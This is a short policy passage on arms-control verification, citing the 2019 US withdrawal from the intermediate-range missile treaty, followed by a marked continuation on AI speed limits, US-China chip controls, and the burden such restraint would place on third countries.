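Weak checks can also drive a leader out of an agreement. The United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 over alleged Russian cheating. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could settle the charge by visiting the other's bases.

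The leaders' restraint may also disadvantage other states. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls in Washington argue that if AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China slows too, which calls for the tightest controls on chips. On that reasoning, restraint depends on widening the gap between the two countries. Governments outside the race would need a licence for their chips and would rely on American companies to judge the extent of their own slowdown.
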